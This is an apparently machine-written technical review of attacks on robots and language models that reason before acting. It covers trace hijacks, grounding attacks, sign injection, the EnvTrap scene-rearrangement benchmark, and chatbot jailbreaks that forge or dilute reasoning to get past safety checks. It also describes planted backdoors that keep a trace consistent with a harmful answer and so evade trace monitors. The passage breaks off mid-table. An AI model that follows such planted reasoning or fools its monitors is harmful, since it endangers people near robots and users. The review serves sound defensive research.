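# Attacks on the reasoning and scene grounding of robots that reason before they act

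## How a robot that reasons in words gets from camera image to movement

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Engineers usually start with a vision-language model, which has already learned about objects and words from pictures and text on the internet, and train it further on recordings of robots doing tasks. Since 2024, several groups have added an intermediate step in which the model generates a plan or a description of the scene, then produces a movement that depends partly on it. Such models now exist for both robot arms and self-driving cars. People can read this intermediate output before the machine moves, but attackers can also target it, either by altering the plan or by falsifying the picture of the scene on which the plan is based.

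In *TRAP*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told a real robot arm to pick up a carrot from a table that also held a knife, and tried to make it pick up the knife without changing the instruction. Whether this can work depends on the steps between the camera image and the movement.

### Two steps where there was one

An ordinary VLA goes straight from input to action. OpenVLA, a leading open model in 2024, takes a camera image and an instruction and outputs seven tokens. Tokens are the units a language model reads and writes, usually pieces of words, but here each one stands for a number in the movement command, rounded to one of 256 levels. On a typical arm, three of the numbers move the gripper, three rotate it, and the last opens or closes it.

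A reasoning VLA generates a reasoning trace first. Huang and colleagues write the process as two steps:

$$r_t \sim P_\theta(r_t \mid r_{<t}, O, I)$$

$$a \sim P_\theta(a \mid R, O, I)$$

$O$ is the observation: the current camera images and any other sensor readings. $I$ is the instruction, "pick up the carrot". $R$ is the complete trace, $r_t$ is its $t$-th token, and $r_{<t}$ is the tokens before it. The action is $a$. $P_\theta$ is the model as a probability distribution with trained parameters $\theta$. The sign $\sim$ means "drawn from" and the vertical bar means "given". The model builds the trace token by token from the image, the instruction and the trace so far. It then draws a movement given the image, the instruction and the finished trace.

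Yin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *DeepThinkVLA*, use the same decomposition and explain why it should help. Many movements are compatible with "Pick up the carrot". Far fewer remain once a trace gives the carrot's location and the next action, lowering the gripper, so the second step is easier to learn than the direct mapping. The first step also takes little training, because the underlying vision-language model already has most of the necessary knowledge.

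The formula also shows where an attacker can interfere. $O$ appears in both lines, so changing what the camera sees can affect the movement directly or through the trace. The second line takes $R$ as an input without checking it against $I$. If the trace names the knife and the instruction names the carrot, the second step receives both, and which has more influence depends on the model's training.

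### The forms a trace takes

DeepThinkVLA, built by Yin and colleagues, reasons in sentences. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026) prints the trace it generated for the instruction to turn on a stove. The trace describes the stove and its knob as on the table and the arm as near them, then ends with the next motion, turning the knob. A trace for the carrot would follow the same pattern. After the trace, the model generates ten consecutive movements in one pass.

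Driving models also reason in words before they act. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) generates a short causal explanation linking something visible on the road to a driving decision. It then generates about six seconds of future path as 64 waypoints, at ten per second. The whole cycle takes 99 milliseconds.

Some traces consist of coordinates instead of prose. *GraspVLA* (Deng, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained on a billion frames of simulated grasping. Its trace gives a box around the target object in the image, then a grasp pose, which is the position and orientation the gripper should have when it closes. A second network, the action expert, generates a short run of movements from the first network's stored activations for the inputs, the box and the pose. Huang and colleagues used this model for the real carrot and knife, where a wrong trace is easy to recognize because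 it puts the box around the knife.

In *MolmoAct*, Lee, Duan and colleagues (2025) rejected sentences because they judged that words lose too much of a movement through space. Their model first generates 100 tokens that summarise depth (how far each part of the scene is from the camera), then a line on the image with one to five points. The first point marks where the gripper is now, and the rest mark where it should go. The model then generates the action tokens. In the carrot example, the line would end on the carrot. A person can also steer the model by drawing the line on the camera image.

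*Vision-Language-Action Instruction Tuning* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents InstructVLA, a model that produces text, mostly subtasks, before it acts. One test instruction is a request for a suitable tool to clean the table, with no object named, so the model has to identify the sponge in its text before the arm can do anything useful. The model then generates latent actions, which are vectors inside the network that people can't read, and an action expert decodes them into movement. Someone reading the trace sees the subtask but not this later stage.

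### How long a trace lasts

Reasoning traces are slow to produce. In *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Zawalski, Chen and colleagues (2024) report that their reasoning model generates 350 tokens per step, compared with 7 for OpenVLA, the model they started from. Regenerating the trace more often keeps it current but slows the robot, and builders differ in how often they do it.

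DeepThinkVLA regenerates its sentences every ten simulation steps, once for each batch of ten movements. GraspVLA runs at about five cycles a second. MolmoAct regenerates its depth tokens and its line at every step. In *MolmoAct2*, Fang, Duan and colleagues (2026) judged this too slow for real-time control, since most of a tabletop stays the same between steps. The reasoning version of their successor model regenerates depth tokens only for the parts of the scene that have changed. InstructVLA stores its text and reuses it over several movements. Zawalski and colleagues tried two ways to save time: keeping the high-level plan fixed for several steps, and running a second copy of the model that updates the plan in the background.

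Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do What You Say*, trained a model that switches between text and action without a fixed interval, using one special token to start text and another to start action. When told to put the soup and the butter in a basket, it writes out the plan, the steps already done and the current step, then acts until it switches back to text.

How often the robot generates a new reasoning trace affects how long an attack lasts. If it generates one every cycle, a trick that works on a single camera frame achieves little, so Huang and colleagues designed their attack to work over many cycles. One bad plan can govern every movement until the next refresh when the software stores the trace instead.

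### A planner with a separate executor

In the second design that attacks target, a language model (often one that can also read images) chooses the steps, and separate software or a second model carries them out. This design is older than the reasoning VLA. Zawalski and colleagues contrast their work with earlier systems in which a language model split a task into subtasks and passed them to existing low-level controllers.

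In *DexGraspVLA* (2025), a system for grasping with a robotic hand, the planner is an off-the-shelf vision-language model. It reads the request, proposes which object to grasp next and marks a box around it in the camera image. The low-level controller, a separate learned model, depends on that box for its target. The planner later checks whether the grasp worked and whether the whole request is complete. An error in interpreting the image could therefore affect both the choice of object and these checks.

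*GraSP-VLA* (2025), which is unrelated to GraspVLA, has a more formal planner. It builds scene graphs from a single demonstration, which record objects and the relations between them, such as a knife on a table. It uses these graphs to derive action descriptions in PDDL, a standard notation for planning software. Each description includes preconditions that must hold before the action starts. When the robot repeats the task, an orchestrator program goes through the preconditions and calls a small trained policy for each action. One policy in its library is described as "Pick up the knife from the table".

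The two designs are not clearly separated. Huang and colleagues class InstructVLA as a planner that guides a low-level policy, while Yang and colleagues present it as one end-to-end model. For security, it is most useful to know where a given robot's plan passes between components, in what form, and whether anything checks it on the way.

### Grounding and scene state

Grounding is the link between the words in an instruction or plan and the objects, places and conditions in the scene. To follow a plan to reach for the carrot, a robot has to identify which part of the image is the carrot. For this reason, Zawalski and colleagues found that the step-by-step reasoning of ordinary language models is not enough for robots, and that a robot model must also "look carefully". Their model's reasoning therefore starts with the restated task, the plan and the current subtask, then gives a simple movement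 such as "move left", and ends with the pixel position of the gripper and a labelled box for every object.

Grounding can fail even without an attacker. *When Reasoning Helps Action* (Karnik, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Alpamayo 1.5, a later version of NVIDIA's driving model. As the car approached a left turn, the trace called for accelerating through the intersection because the light for straight traffic was green. The trace described that light correctly but reached the wrong conclusion, because a yellow arrow governed the turn.

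Scene state is the record of objects, positions, properties and feedback that a planner receives as fact. A reasoning VLA often has no separate record. It works directly from the image, and only its reasoning trace shows how it interpreted the scene. Planners with an executor more often have an explicit record, such as a list of detected objects, a scene graph, or a message that the last grasp succeeded. Software can check preconditions against such a record. But if the labels of the carrot and the knife are swapped in the record, the planner can reason correctly and still send the gripper to the knife instead of the carrot.

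### Why builders added the reasoning

The first reason was generalisation, meaning performance on objects, scenes and instructions absent from the training data. Zawalski and colleagues trained OpenVLA to produce traces like those described above and compared it with the same model without them, in 314 trials per method on a real robot arm. Success on tasks with unfamiliar objects, instructions and spatial relations rose by 28 percentage points, with no additional robot recordings. Object detectors and a large language model generated the training traces automatically for existing recordings, and Yin and colleagues later made theirs in a similar way.

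Later comparisons also mostly found that intermediate steps help. Deng and colleagues tested GraspVLA on object types for which it had no movement data. Success was 53.3% without the intermediate steps, 76.7% with boxes, and 93.3% with boxes and grasp poses. Each figure is based on about 30 grasps, so the last two differ by only about five grasps. Yin and colleagues kept the architecture and training procedure fixed, and success in simulation rose from 93.8% without a trace to 97.0% with one. They also found that traces do harm when used carelessly. Adding sentences to an existing model that produces text and movement through the same token-by-token process lowered average success from 85.5% to 81.3% and made each decision take four times as long.

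The other reason was oversight, since people can read a trace and correct it. Zawalski and colleagues showed that a correction in plain language can help a failing robot succeed. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* similarly lists safety cross-checks during driving and human-readable reasons among the advantages of written reasoning. Both hopes depend on the trace having some influence on the movement. If it does, anyone who can falsify the trace can also influence the movement to some extent.

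### LIBERO, and two meanings of success

Many of the experiments on these models use LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves household objects. Its four standard suites have ten tasks each. Trinh and colleagues examined the task files to see what each suite requires of the instruction. The last column gives the success rates that Yin and colleagues report for DeepThinkVLA without an attack.

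| Suite | Scenes | What the words must supply | DeepThinkVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Goal | 1 | the goal itself, one of ten | 96.4% |
| LIBERO-Spatial | 1 | which of two identical bowls goes on the plate | 96.6% |
| LIBERO-Object | 10 | which object goes in the basket | 99.0% |
| LIBERO-Long | 9 | little, since the scene fixes the task | 96.2% |

LIBERO-Goal is the only suite in which language alone determines the goal. All ten of its tasks share one scene, so the image doesn't show whether the robot should turn on the stove or do one of the other nine tasks. In LIBERO-Spatial the goal is always to put a bowl on a plate, and in LIBERO-Object it is always to put something in a basket. In LIBERO-Long nearly every task has its own scene, so a model could work out what to do from the picture. Corrupting the words in those three suites may have little effect simply because the robot hardly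 needs them. Trinh and colleagues therefore ran their main experiment on LIBERO-Goal.

Karnik and colleagues wanted to test whether better traces would improve DeepThinkVLA, but its scores on the standard benchmark were already too high to show much improvement. They switched to LIBERO-Plus, a harder variant that changes textures and lighting and adds distracting objects. Yin and colleagues report a score of 79.0% for DeepThinkVLA on LIBERO-Plus.

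Task success in these tests means that the robot reached the commanded goal. In the version that Karnik and colleagues use, the goal condition must hold for at least ten consecutive simulation steps before time runs out, so a brief touch does not count. Huang and colleagues count an attack as successful only when the robot completes the behaviour the attacker chose. In the carrot and knife example, picking up the carrot is a task success, picking up the knife is an attack success, and knocking the carrot off the table or freezing is neither. An attack that cuts task success from 95% to 10% may therefore have made the robot obey the attacker nearly every time or never. The ordinary LIBERO score does not distinguish these cases, because the simulator checks only the goal in the original instruction.

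## What counts as hijacked reasoning and what counts as a grounding failure

A robot told to pick up a carrot may grab a knife instead because an attacker altered its plan or its perception of the table, or because the kitchen was dark. The arm moves the same way in each case, but the remedies differ, so the definitions depend on what went wrong before the arm moved.

### The two definitions

A reasoning hijack is an attack that changes the reasoning trace so that the agent pursues something other than its instruction. In the two-step formula, $I$ is still "pick up the carrot", but the attack has produced a trace $R'$ with a different goal, one involving a knife. The model then samples its movement from $P_\theta(a \mid R', O, I)$. Anyone can spot the mismatch by comparing the trace with the instruction, without looking at the table.

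A grounding attack makes the agent's account of the scene false, so that sound reasoning leads to a wrong action. For example, the plan is still to pick up the carrot, but the trace places the carrot on the left, where the knife is, and every later step follows correctly from that mistake. Finding the error requires comparing the trace with what is actually on the table, because the trace is consistent with the instruction.

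Hijacked reasoning is harder to tell from a grounding failure when the trace contains no words. In GraspVLA, a box around the knife could mean that the model has taken the knife as its goal or that it has mistaken the knife for the carrot, and the coordinates would be the same in both cases. Huang and colleagues call their attack on this model a hijack. That seems right, but only because of their method, which was to compute a printed pattern that would produce a trace they had chosen in advance.

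### Failures that look similar

A perception error is a security failure only if an attacker causes it. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares a robot that misses an obstacle on its own with one that misses the same obstacle because of an adversarial patch. Only the second is a security failure, even though the collision may be identical. The driving model that relied on the wrong traffic light at a left turn also made its error without an attacker.

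In a jailbreak, the user types or speaks the harmful request, so $I$ itself changes and the trace can fully agree with it. BadRobot, a 2024 attack, used spoken requests to get robots to act unsafely even when their written answers looked safe. RoboPAIR automated the search for jailbreak prompts and, according to Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) in *SoK*, was the first to jailbreak a commercially deployed robot.

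Many adversarial patches only make the robot fail. Huang and colleagues describe most earlier attacks on VLAs as untargeted, meaning they lower task success without steering the robot towards a particular outcome. Attacks on the reasoning trace can also be untargeted. Trinh and colleagues corrupted the sentences in DeepThinkVLA's trace directly, and Gong and colleagues report that this degraded its performance. If corrupting the trace only lowers performance, the attack is not a completed hijack.

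A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants during training and that a trigger later activates. Planting it changes the model's parameters, $\theta$, before the robot receives an instruction.

### Where an attacker can get in

Liu, Guo and colleagues classify each attack by the first trust boundary the attacker crosses, meaning the earliest point at which the attacker makes information inside the robot untrustworthy. They record the technique separately, which is useful because the entry point alone doesn't determine whether an attack is a hijack or a grounding attack. For example, an attacker could use a card on the table to try to hijack the robot's reasoning, by ordering it to take the knife, or to try to give it a false account of the scene, by labeling the knife "carrot".

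Their scheme has twelve entry points. The table covers the six that matter most for reasoning and grounding.

| Entry point | Access the attacker needs | What changes in the formula | Where researchers have tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The user's channel, typed or spoken; some attacks also use the model's parameters | $I$, in both steps | Simulation and real robots |
| Text in the scene | A spot where the camera will read a sign or label | $O$, in both steps; the words then compete with $I$ | Simulation and real robots |
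| Camera image | A spot in view for a printed pattern, plus the model's parameters or a similar model to work from | $O$, in both steps | Simulation and real robots |
| Scene state | Write access to the record, or to a message that feeds it | The record that stands in for $O$ when the planner forms $R$ | Simulation and an experimental robot software system; on a real robot only together with poisoned training |
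| The trace itself | Write access inside the robot's software, between the two steps | $R$, in the second step only | Simulation |
| Training data | The data or the model files, before deployment | $\theta$, in both steps | Simulation and real robots |

The last column is based mainly on the list of 58 attack studies that Liu, Guo and colleagues compiled up to August 15, 2026. The column is open to some dispute. For example, their list says POEX, a jailbreak that searches for harmful plans a robot can carry out, was tested only in simulation, but *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of it on real robots.

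Trinh and colleagues edited the trace directly in simulation. Huang and colleagues changed the trace of a real arm from outside, with a printed pattern in front of the camera. So researchers have shown on real hardware that the trace is a possible target, but not that it is a practical entry point. An attacker who can already write into the robot's software between its two steps could probably also send false movement commands, and would have little need to alter the reasoning. Direct edits are more useful as an experiment, because they isolate the effect of $R$ by holding $O$ and $I$ fixed.

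### How the 2026 surveys divide the field

Four surveys published between April and August 2026 each classify these attacks differently. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) separates attacks during training from attacks during use. It divides the latter into semantic jailbreaks, visual perturbations and physical interventions, and has no separate group for attacks on the reasoning trace. Li, Zheng and colleagues organize attacks by the robot's capabilities, from perception through cognition, planning and action to systems with memory and tools. Gong and colleagues classify risks by whether they originate in the model, the robot's own pipeline, outside services or governance.

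These choices separate attacks that belong together. The printed pattern of Huang and colleagues and the edited sentences of Trinh and colleagues both act on a reasoning trace. Gong and colleagues class the pattern as visual manipulation of the model and the edited sentences as "plan-hijack" in the robot's pipeline, so the two appear in different layers. Li, Zheng and colleagues do have a category called chain-of-thought hijacking, but it contains only two papers: Trinh and colleagues, and an attack on a reasoning model with no robot. (They also cite a 2026 attack called TRAP, which is easy to confuse with the work of Huang and colleagues. It is a different paper, about planners that rank imagined futures.)

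Liu, Guo and colleagues come closest to keeping the two together, because they allow several labels per attack. Both carry the label for reasoning and internal representations, and the printed pattern also carries the perception label because it enters there. Of their 58 attack studies, 12 have the reasoning label, 29 have the perception label and only 4 have the scene state label. The count of 12 probably overstates interest in written reasoning, since the reasoning label also covers attention and hidden activations. They warn that this label could become an "unfalsifiable catch-all category", and that paper counts measure research attention, not risk.

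Commands on signs cause the most disagreement. Li, Zheng and colleagues classify CHAI, an attack that places misleading signs where a robot will read them, as a jailbreak, although nobody types anything to the robot. Gong and colleagues classify it as visual manipulation, although the robot reads the sign correctly. The two surveys also differ on how much access to the model the attacker needs. Gong and colleagues list none, while Li, Zheng and colleagues describe an attack that uses the model's internals. They may be describing different stages, since anyone can put up a sign but finding the most effective wording can require more access.

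Backdoors span training and use. Li, Yin and colleagues list SilentDrift, which adds small errors to a sequence of planned movements, among attacks on deployed robots. Gong and colleagues list it as a compromise of the model during development. Liu, Guo and colleagues classify attacks by where the attacker first gets in, so under their rule SilentDrift belongs to training, whatever triggers it later.

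### Hard cases

Suppose a robot is told to pick up a carrot, and an attacker gets its reasoning trace to name a knife instead, but the arm still picks up the carrot. The hijack has failed because the robot followed its instruction. The attack can still do damage, since a person or program monitoring the trace might stop a robot that was behaving correctly. How often a hijack fails this way depends on the model. When Huang and colleagues paired an instruction with the trace for a different task, GraspVLA followed the trace, while in the other two models they tested, neither the instruction nor the trace clearly determined the action.

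The reverse case is a sound trace followed by a wrong action. The trace says to pick up the carrot and gives its true position, and the gripper goes to the knife. If an attacker caused this, the interference reached the second step without passing through the reasoning, and the attack is neither a hijack nor a grounding attack. Li, Yin and colleagues describe a gap of this kind in their account of BadRobot. Given the attacker's prompt, which takes the place of the instruction and is written $I'$ here, the model is almost certain to refuse in words. Its movements can still satisfy

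$$\sum_{a \in U} P_\theta(a \mid O, I') > \gamma$$

where $U$ is the set of unsafe movements and $\gamma$ the threshold above which the robot acts. The combined probability of the unsafe movements is then high enough for one of them to go ahead, and reading the words would not reveal the danger.

A genuine sign is harder to judge. Suppose a kitchen manager has put a notice on the wall for the staff that says "Put all knives in the sink", and a robot reads it and reaches for the knife. The robot's camera worked and the notice is real, so its account of the scene is true. Liu, Guo and colleagues attribute this kind of mistake to a confusion about authority, because the robot treats a description of its surroundings as an order. Without an attacker it is an accident, even though the trace looks just like a hijacked one. If someone moves the same notice to the table so that the robot will read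 it, that is scene-text injection, even though the manager wrote every word. Robots can't simply ignore all signs, since a self-driving car has to obey some of them. Liu, Guo and colleagues conclude that a robot needs to know what each source of information is allowed to change, as well as what it means.

### EnvTrap: nothing false, and still an attack

The hardest case for the definitions comes from *EnvTrap* (Liu, Lei and colleagues, November 2026), which studies an attacker who can only rearrange objects already in the scene. The attacker cannot tamper with the instruction, the model or the sensors, and cannot add objects. In the paper's example, a robot told to clear a desk can safely remove a certain object in one layout, but in the trap layout that object supports something heavy, which falls when the robot takes the support away. In the carrot example, an attacker might rest the knife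 on the carrot, so that lifting the carrot sends the knife off the table.

The attack succeeds when

$$h(Y(\pi, I, E_{\text{safe}})) = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad h(Y(\pi, I, E_{\text{trap}})) = 1$$

where $\pi$ is the robot's control model, $I$ the instruction, $E$ the arrangement of the scene and $Y$ the outcome. The function $h$ is 1 if the outcome is hazardous and 0 otherwise.

Robots might fail in a trap layout because it looks unusual. To rule this out, the researchers built a third version of each scene, the null-trap, with the same objects in an equally odd arrangement but without the danger. In the desk example, the heavy object stands beside the support instead of on it. Each set of three scenes had to pass three tests. The trap had to stay stable for 30 seconds with the robot still. The same action had to cause harm in the trap but not in the other two layouts. Five volunteers had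 to find the layouts plausible. The benchmark has 143 of these three-scene templates in seven task families, with hazards that include collisions, drops and unsuitable materials in a microwave.

The researchers tested four VLAs (OpenVLA, π0, RT-2 and RDT), a simpler camera-to-movement policy called ACT, and two world models, which predict how a scene will develop. The last column gives the share of actions that were identical in the safe and trap layouts.

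| Model | Success in safe layout | Hazard in trap | Hazard in null-trap | Identical actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 81.4% | 80.0% | 1.4% | 84.3% |
| π0 | 95.7% | 92.9% | 0.0% | 90.0% |
| RT-2 | 84.3% | 81.4% | 0.7% | 85.7% |
| ACT | 85.7% | 84.3% | 0.7% | 87.1% |
| RDT | 88.6% | 78.6% | 0.0% | 82.9% |
| Cosmos Policy | 85.7% | 81.4% | 0.7% | 88.6% |
| DreamZero | 80.0% | 86.4% | 0.0% | 84.3% |

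The null-trap column is the strongest evidence, showing that odd arrangements almost never caused harm unless the dangerous relation was present. A stricter count treats the attack as successful only if the same pair of scenes ends safely in one layout and hazardously in the other. By that count, the attack succeeded in 55.7% to 87.1% of pairs. The pattern also held on physical robots, where the researchers first ran OpenVLA and π0 on three task families, with 60 trials per layout for each model.

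Every model identified the object it was supposed to handle in 100% of scenes, which Liu, Lei and colleagues take as a sign that perception was not the problem. That conclusion may be premature, because the measure covers only the target object and can't show whether a model detected that one thing was resting on another. The models may have missed this relation, or they may have detected it and failed to predict the fall. Their near-chance scores on predicting consequences fit both explanations. People reached 95.7% balanced accuracy on 30 sampled scenes.

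EnvTrap falls outside both definitions on either explanation, because the attacker has not changed anyone's goal or made anything the robot observes false. A trace that read "pick up the carrot, which is under the knife" would match both the instruction and the table, but acting on it would still be dangerous. EnvTrap also does not clearly fit any of the twelve entry points of Liu, Guo and colleagues. Attacks that move objects are somewhat older than EnvTrap. Li, Yin and colleagues describe AARONS, a 2025 attack that shifts landmarks so that a navigating robot loses its way. AARONS relies on the robot's outdated expectations, whereas EnvTrap works on a robot that can see the new arrangement in full.

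The researchers also trained a separate vision-language model on EnvTrap scenes as a guard that predicts whether a proposed action would end badly and blocks it if so. In simulation, the guard cut the hazard rate of the five action policies by an average of 76.3 percentage points. For π0, the hazard rate fell from 92.9% to 4.3%, but success in safe layouts also fell, from 95.7% to 86.4%. On templates excluded from the guard's training, π0's hazard rate was 5.7%. On physical robots, the guard cut the hazard rate by 62.9 points. Prompting for step-by-step reasoning with the same amount of computation cut it by 47.0 points in simulation, leaving a hazard in roughly a third of the trap scenes.

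## How the reasoning of language models has been hijacked

Attacks on written reasoning began with chatbots. OpenAI's o1 and similar models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and use part of it to check whether a request breaks the developer's rules. Three attacks published in 2025 got past this check by interfering with the reasoning, although many researchers had expected the check to make the models harder to misuse. All three are jailbreaks, so the attacker is the user. In the carrot example, the user wants the carrot, and the attacker is someone else who wants the knife.

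The structure under attack is much the same, though. Chen, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Strong but Brittle*, write the output of a reasoning model as

$$p(y \mid x) = p(y^{(r)} \mid x)\; p(y^{(a)} \mid x, y^{(r)})$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y^{(r)}$ the reasoning and $y^{(a)}$ the answer. This is the two-step process of a reasoning VLA, with an answer in place of the movement.

### Imitating the model's working notes

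*H-CoT* (Kuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides o1's visible reasoning into two phases. In the justification phase, the model checks whether its policy allows an answer, and in the execution phase, it works out what the answer should contain.

The first attempt added a forged justification to the prompt, stating that the request complied with the policy. o1 consistently refused, even when the justification was combined with other forged reasoning. Imitating only the execution phase worked. The added text resembled o1's notes from the middle of a task, and o1 usually continued from there without checking the policy.

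The test set had 50 requests on ten topics, including terrorism and economic crime, each presented as teaching material. o1 gave a harmful answer in 0.8% of attempts without an attack and in 94.6% with the imitated notes. The rate rose from 1.2% to 97.6% for o1-pro and from 8.4% to 98.0% for o3-mini, even though the notes imitated o1's style. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking were also vulnerable, but their results are weaker evidence about hijacking because, without an attack, DeepSeek-R1 refused only about 20% of the requests and Gemini under 10%.

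Kuo and colleagues suggest that a forged justification fails because the model can compare it directly with its policy, and training has made that check reliable. A half-finished solution contains no single statement to compare. They offer this as an analogy, not a proof.

### Diluting the check with harmless reasoning

The next attack makes the model reason for a long time about something harmless. Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025) began *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* with a pilot that gave 100 harmful instructions to s1-32B, an open model. The model complied with 27% of them when they cut its reasoning to a short placeholder, 51% when it reasoned at its natural length, and 80% when the prompt encouraged longer reasoning.

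In the full attack, a second language model writes a long, harmless puzzle that leads up to the harmful request, then revises the puzzle based on the target's responses. The researchers tested the attack on 100 items from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, and ran H-CoT on the same models for comparison.

| Model | H-CoT | Chain-of-Thought Hijacking |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | 99% |
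| o4-mini | 65% | 94% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 66% | 100% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 11% | 94% |

The length of the reasoning may only partly explain the attack's success. On GPT-5-mini, which has a setting for how much it reasons, the attack succeeded on 72% of 50 requests at the minimal setting, 76% at low and 68% at high. If long reasoning alone defeated the safety check, the attack should have done much worse at the minimal setting. Zhao and colleagues caution that the setting and the visible length of the reasoning are related but separate. Some of the success may also come from disguising the request as part of a puzzle.

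They call their explanation refusal dilution, and tested it inside Qwen3-14B, an open model with 40 layers. They compared the model's average activations (the numbers a network computes internally for each token) on harmful and harmless instructions. The difference, scaled to length 1, gives a refusal direction, $v$. Removing it from the activations raised compliance with harmful instructions from 11% to 91%. Adding it cut compliance with harmless instructions from 94% to 1%. The strength of the refusal signal at a given moment is then

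$$s = h \cdot v$$

Here $h$ is the model's activation at the final token of the input, and the dot product measures how far $h$ points along $v$. As the puzzle reasoning grew from about 1,000 to 47,000 tokens, this signal weakened for harmful instructions, especially in the late layers, but hardly changed for harmless ones.

They then looked for a cause in attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token influences the current one. For each attention head (one of many units in a layer that do this in parallel), they computed

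$$\text{AttnRatio} = \frac{\sum_{t \in H} \alpha_t}{\sum_{t \in P} \alpha_t}$$

where $\alpha_t$ is the attention to prompt token $t$, $H$ is the set of tokens in the harmful instruction and $P$ the set in the puzzle. The prompt was the same at every length, so only the added reasoning could change the ratio. It fell as the reasoning grew, mainly in layers 15 to 35. Disabling six of the heads with the clearest decline weakened the refusal signal more than disabling six random heads.

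This is good evidence that those heads support refusal in Qwen3-14B. A stronger test of dilution would be to restore the lost attention and see whether the refusals return. Zhao and colleagues suggest something similar as a future defence. It is harder to establish whether the commercial models failed for the same reason, because outside researchers can't inspect their activations.

### Replacing the trace

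Chen and colleagues went further and supplied the reasoning themselves. In the strongest of their four attacks, the model receives a complete chain of reasoning written for the attacker's purpose and answers as if the reasoning were its own. They tested two of OpenAI's open gpt-oss models, accessed through online services, on 1,883 harmful requests from five test sets. Without an attack, the models refused nearly all the requests. With the reasoning replaced, the attack succeeded on 88% to 92% of requests for the smaller model and 94% to 97% for the larger one, depending on the test set.

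Their experiments inside the smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, matter more for robots than these rates do. When they fed the model its own earlier reasoning as though a user had typed it, the next-token probabilities were identical to those in normal use, so the model could not distinguish supplied reasoning from its own. They then copied activations from the reasoning stage of a run that ended in refusal into a run that ended in compliance. The outcome flipped on all 50 prompts, which showed that the reasoning was causing the answer. Injected reasoning also changed the model's conclusions on 80% of factual test questions unrelated to safety.

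Simple filters on the input or output stopped the crudest of the four attacks, but replacing the model's reasoning still worked in 54% to 85% of cases.

### How well the numbers hold up

The attacks often succeed less when other groups run them. H-CoT's success rate was 94.6% on o1 in the original tests, 11% to 66% in the table above, and about 6% on gpt-oss-20b when Chen and colleagues ran it on one of their test sets. In *Unreal Thinking*, Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tried both H-CoT and Chain-of-Thought Hijacking on three small open models and got success rates between 5% and 33%. Some of this gap is due to the targets, since those small models aren't built for long reasoning. Some may be due to the rerun itself, since the original work didn't include code for generating the imitation notes and Chen and colleagues had to generate their own.

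Newer models have also superseded the commercial models used in these tests. The most direct evidence on their successors comes from a later version of *Strong but Brittle*, which tests replaced reasoning and a rephrasing attack on GPT-5, GPT-5.4-nano and Claude Opus 4.8. Harm scores, which run from 0 for a refusal to 100 for a detailed harmful answer, ranged from 42.2 for GPT-5.4-nano down to 13.9 for Claude Opus 4.8. The attacks still work on these stronger models, but less well than replaced reasoning did on the gpt-oss models, where it scored over 70 on the same test set.

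Broader jailbreak tests are consistent with this. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) used general methods, such as automated search and persuasion, on 7,826 harmful requests. The most effective family of attacks succeeded on 8.8% of requests for Fable 5.1, 8.5% for Opus 4.8 and 5.0% for Fable 5. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which also covers GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5, found that higher reasoning levels generally make models harder to jailbreak. That seems to contradict refusal dilution, but both findings could be right if the effect depends on what the model reasons about. Unlike extra reasoning about a puzzle, extra reasoning about the request gives the model more chances to detect a trick.

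An attack's success rate against the model alone can also overstate the danger of a product that uses the model. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) notes that most of the 28 jailbreaks it studied do not defeat the separate classifiers that now screen commercial chatbots. A robot that runs an open model on its own computer has no such classifiers unless its builder adds them.

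### Hijacks planted in advance

An attacker can also plant a backdoor before anyone uses the model. *Rethinking Reasoning* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) surveys these backdoors. Some make the model skip its reasoning when a trigger appears, and others insert a false rule into the reasoning. BadChain, a 2024 attack, leaves the model's parameters unchanged and puts faulty worked examples in the prompt, which the model then imitates. According to *Rethinking Reasoning*, models that reason better are more susceptible to BadChain.

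Chang and colleagues hid their backdoor in an adapter, a small add-on file that users download to improve an open model. They trained it in two stages. The first stage used 500 poisoned examples to teach the model to give harmful answers after a trigger phrase while its reasoning stayed harmless or even pointed towards refusal. The second used 80 more examples to teach it reasoning that matched the harmful answers. On AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, the three small models gave harmful answers to 99–100% of requests with the trigger and 0–2% of requests without it.

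The trigger already controlled the answer after the first stage, when the trace pointed the other way. The matching trace came later, so this result does not show that the trace produces the answer. Still, a monitor comparing the finished trace with the answer would find that they agree. Further training on safety-minded reasoning cut the attack's success rate on AdvBench to about 1% or less for the two models with reported results, but the models also refused more safe requests. For Qwen2.5-7B, such refusals rose from 16% to 30%.

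Two groups have planted backdoors in agents that act in a physical scene. In *BEAT* (2025), Zhan, Ha and colleagues used objects as triggers. Their agent works normally on a task such as cleaning a room until a knife comes into view, then picks up the knife and puts it on the sofa. In a second simulator, the trigger is a vase, and the agent drops it on the floor. The attacker trains the model on normal and malicious demonstrations, then on pairs of nearly identical views with and without the trigger object. A user who downloads the model sees it perform well on ordinary tasks.

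In *Compromising Embodied Agents with Contextual Backdoor Attacks*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) targeted planners that write short programs for a robot. They poisoned some of the worked examples in GPT-3.5's prompt without changing the model's parameters. When the instruction contains an ordinary trigger word such as "put", the model writes a program with a hidden defect that takes effect only if the robot then sees a particular object. In one test, an agent asked for a banana threw a blue phone into the bin. The attacker must also supply a function that the program calls. The function has an innocent name, so someone reading the program would see nothing wrong.

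| Attack and model | Simulated test | Attack success | False activation | Success on normal tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
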